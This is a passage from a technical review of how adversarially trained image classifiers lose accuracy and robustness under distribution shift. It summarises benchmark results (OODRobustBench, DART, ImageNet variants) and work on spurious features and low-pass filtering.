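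Four domains are too few to rule out a relationship. Photographs are a questionable example of an unseen domain because, if these networks also started from ImageNet weights, they had already learned from over a million photographs. Still, the result is what we would expect from the two-band model, where overall similarity did not determine protection either.

*DART* (2024) gives a similar result for AutoAttack. Networks adversarially trained on PACS photographs had nearly the same clean accuracy on paintings (71.0%), cartoons (71.4%) and sketches (69.3%). Under attack, their accuracy fell to 31.1%, 48.6% and 59.6%, respectively. Sketches look least like photographs, but the networks kept 86% of their correct answers on them, compared with 44% on paintings. One likely reason is that dark lines on white paper have strong contrast, so a small change to each pixel matters less.

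Accuracy on paintings under attack rose from 31.1% to 58.5% when adversarial training used images from the target domain, with labels guessed by a network. An engineer with unlabelled images from the new domain can therefore recover much of the lost protection, but must repeat the adversarial training.

### Hundreds of robust networks

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the same kind of loss for 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained. It used the fifteen standard corruptions and four natural test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and attacked the shifted images with the same perturbation budget as in training. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so it used MM5, a faster attack whose results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

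Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget, and 27 points on ImageNet. The table shows the network with the highest robust accuracy on the source data in each group. The shifted scores give equal weight to corruptions and natural shifts.

| Best network, in % | Source, clean | Source, attacked | Shifted, clean | Shifted, attacked | Attacked ÷ clean, source | Attacked ÷ clean, shifted |
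|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 44.4 | 76 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.8 | 89 | 76 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.9 | 59.8 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 76 | 51 |

Even the best networks lose both accuracy and adversarial robustness in new domains. The first network in the table loses about 13 points of each.

Like clean accuracy, robust accuracy on shifted data was linearly related to its value on the source data, with an R² above 0.9 for most shifts. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the source data had no evident correlation with robust accuracy on shifted images. Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical network with perfect source robustness and predicted 66%, 71% and 43% robust accuracy under shift for the three groups. These figures extrapolate far beyond any existing network, but they suggest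 that better source robustness alone will not solve the problem.

Results also varied widely between shifts, which the average doesn't show. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and 32 under reduced contrast, two of the corruptions on which Yin's low-pass filter had lowered clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a 10-point gain in source robustness brought a gain of only about 1 point in fog. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy usually fell by 9 points, but it fell by 46 with one training method, so a network's results can be much worse than the trend.

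Methods designed for natural shift did not protect against adversarial attacks. CARD-Deck, the top entry on a ranking for corrupted images, scored 83.5% on shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 0.5% with one.

### The effect on unattacked images

Adversarial training also changes which natural shifts a network can handle. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same network designs, including ResNet-50 and the vision transformer Swin-B. None of the images in this table were altered by an adversarial attack.

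| Clean accuracy in % | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.9 | 63.3 | 17.9 | 35.4 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1 | 53.0 | 9.1 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 83.4 | 72.3 | 25.5 | 46.6 | 32.4 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.8 | 64.5 | 15.5 | 53.5 | 39.3 |

Both adversarially trained networks were less accurate on new photographs, especially on ObjectNet's unusual scenes and views, and more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness, but whether adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy depends on the shift.

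To look for a reason, they found the narrowest low-pass filter through which the network still gave the right answer for each correctly classified image. This filter was on average 10% to 29% narrower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones of the same design. Adversarial training thus has part of the effect of a low-pass filter, as Yin and colleagues suspected. This probably helps with drawings. But unlike a network with a fixed filter, an adversarially trained network can still use high frequencies where they remain reliable.

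The losses on ObjectNet have a different explanation, the network's reliance on spurious features. These features, such as a photograph's background, predict the label in the training data without determining it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase this reliance.

The argument uses linear regression and is easiest to see with two features. Suppose a core feature and a background feature are nearly identical in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives almost the same prediction as a weight of ½ on each. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can shift the prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 when the model uses only the core feature and √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71 when it uses both,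 so using the background weakens the attack by about 29%.

If an attack can change each feature by at most ε, it can shift the prediction by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so using the background reduces the shift only if the background varies on a larger scale than the core feature. If it varies three times as much, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same prediction and reduces the attack's effect to a third.

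Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-9, which includes images with swapped backgrounds. They compared accuracy when the new background came from the same class and when it came from a random class. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background no longer matched, while one trained with the largest Euclidean budget lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with Euclidean budgets depended on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained with per-pixel budgets.

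Spurious features can provide some of the protection against attack. In another experiment, the team tinted CIFAR-10 images so that red usually indicated one half of the classes and green the other. When the tint was more reliable, accuracy under attack was higher on test images with the same pattern. This protection should disappear on a target dataset where the tint no longer matches the class.

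This could help explain the results on TerraIncognita, where each wildlife camera is fixed and the background changes only from one camera to another. Alhamoud and colleagues did not test this, and they trained with per-pixel budgets, for which the effect is weaker. A low-pass filter would be unlikely to help, since it keeps tints and the coarse structure of backgrounds.

### Filters beside adversarial training

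PGD training, like filtering, evidently protects some new datasets much better than others. With PGD training, the share of correct answers that survived the attack ranged from 14% to 75% on the unseen domains. With the plain filter on CLIP, it ranged from 12% on EuroSAT to 80% on STL10. A filter's poor result on one new dataset is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in filtering, because the dataset may be hard to protect by any method.

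Despite the similar ranges, adversarial training protects better against informed attackers. The filter faced perturbations of 1/255 from an attacker who ignored it, while the adversarially trained networks faced informed attacks of 2/255. Plain filters in front of ordinary networks have given almost no protection against informed attackers even on the original dataset, whereas adversarial training gives a great deal and usually keeps a useful part of it in a new domain.

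This comparison is indirect because the experiments used different datasets, networks and attacks. Nie's benchmark includes both the filter and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, but its attacks apparently targeted ordinary CLIP. Li and colleagues excluded most defences that preprocess images because researchers do not yet agree on how to attack such defences fairly.

Some recent work still tests natural shift and attacks separately. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests medical classifiers on corrupted images in one experiment and under AutoAttack at 4/255 in another. Separate tests like these would have missed the loss of protection at the new Camelyon17 hospital, which appears only under attacks on the shifted images.

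A plain low-pass filter would be easy to compare directly with adversarial training. Li and colleagues admit only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation while classifying. This excludes JPEG compression, because its rounding leaves no usable gradients, and CSR, because it runs an optimisation while classifying. A network with a fixed low-pass filter meets all three conditions. An experimenter could choose the filter's cutoff on the source domains of PACS or TerraIncognita and train four networks, one with the filter, one with adversarial training, one with both and one with neither. The experimenter could then attack all four on the unseen domain.

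The effect of combining adversarial training with frequency filtering is the hardest to predict. Räber and colleagues found that compression lowered the accuracy of robust networks trained without it. Adversarially trained networks already depend less on fine detail, so a filter should reduce their clean accuracy less than it reduces that of ordinary networks. For the same reason, it would probably also add less protection against attacks.
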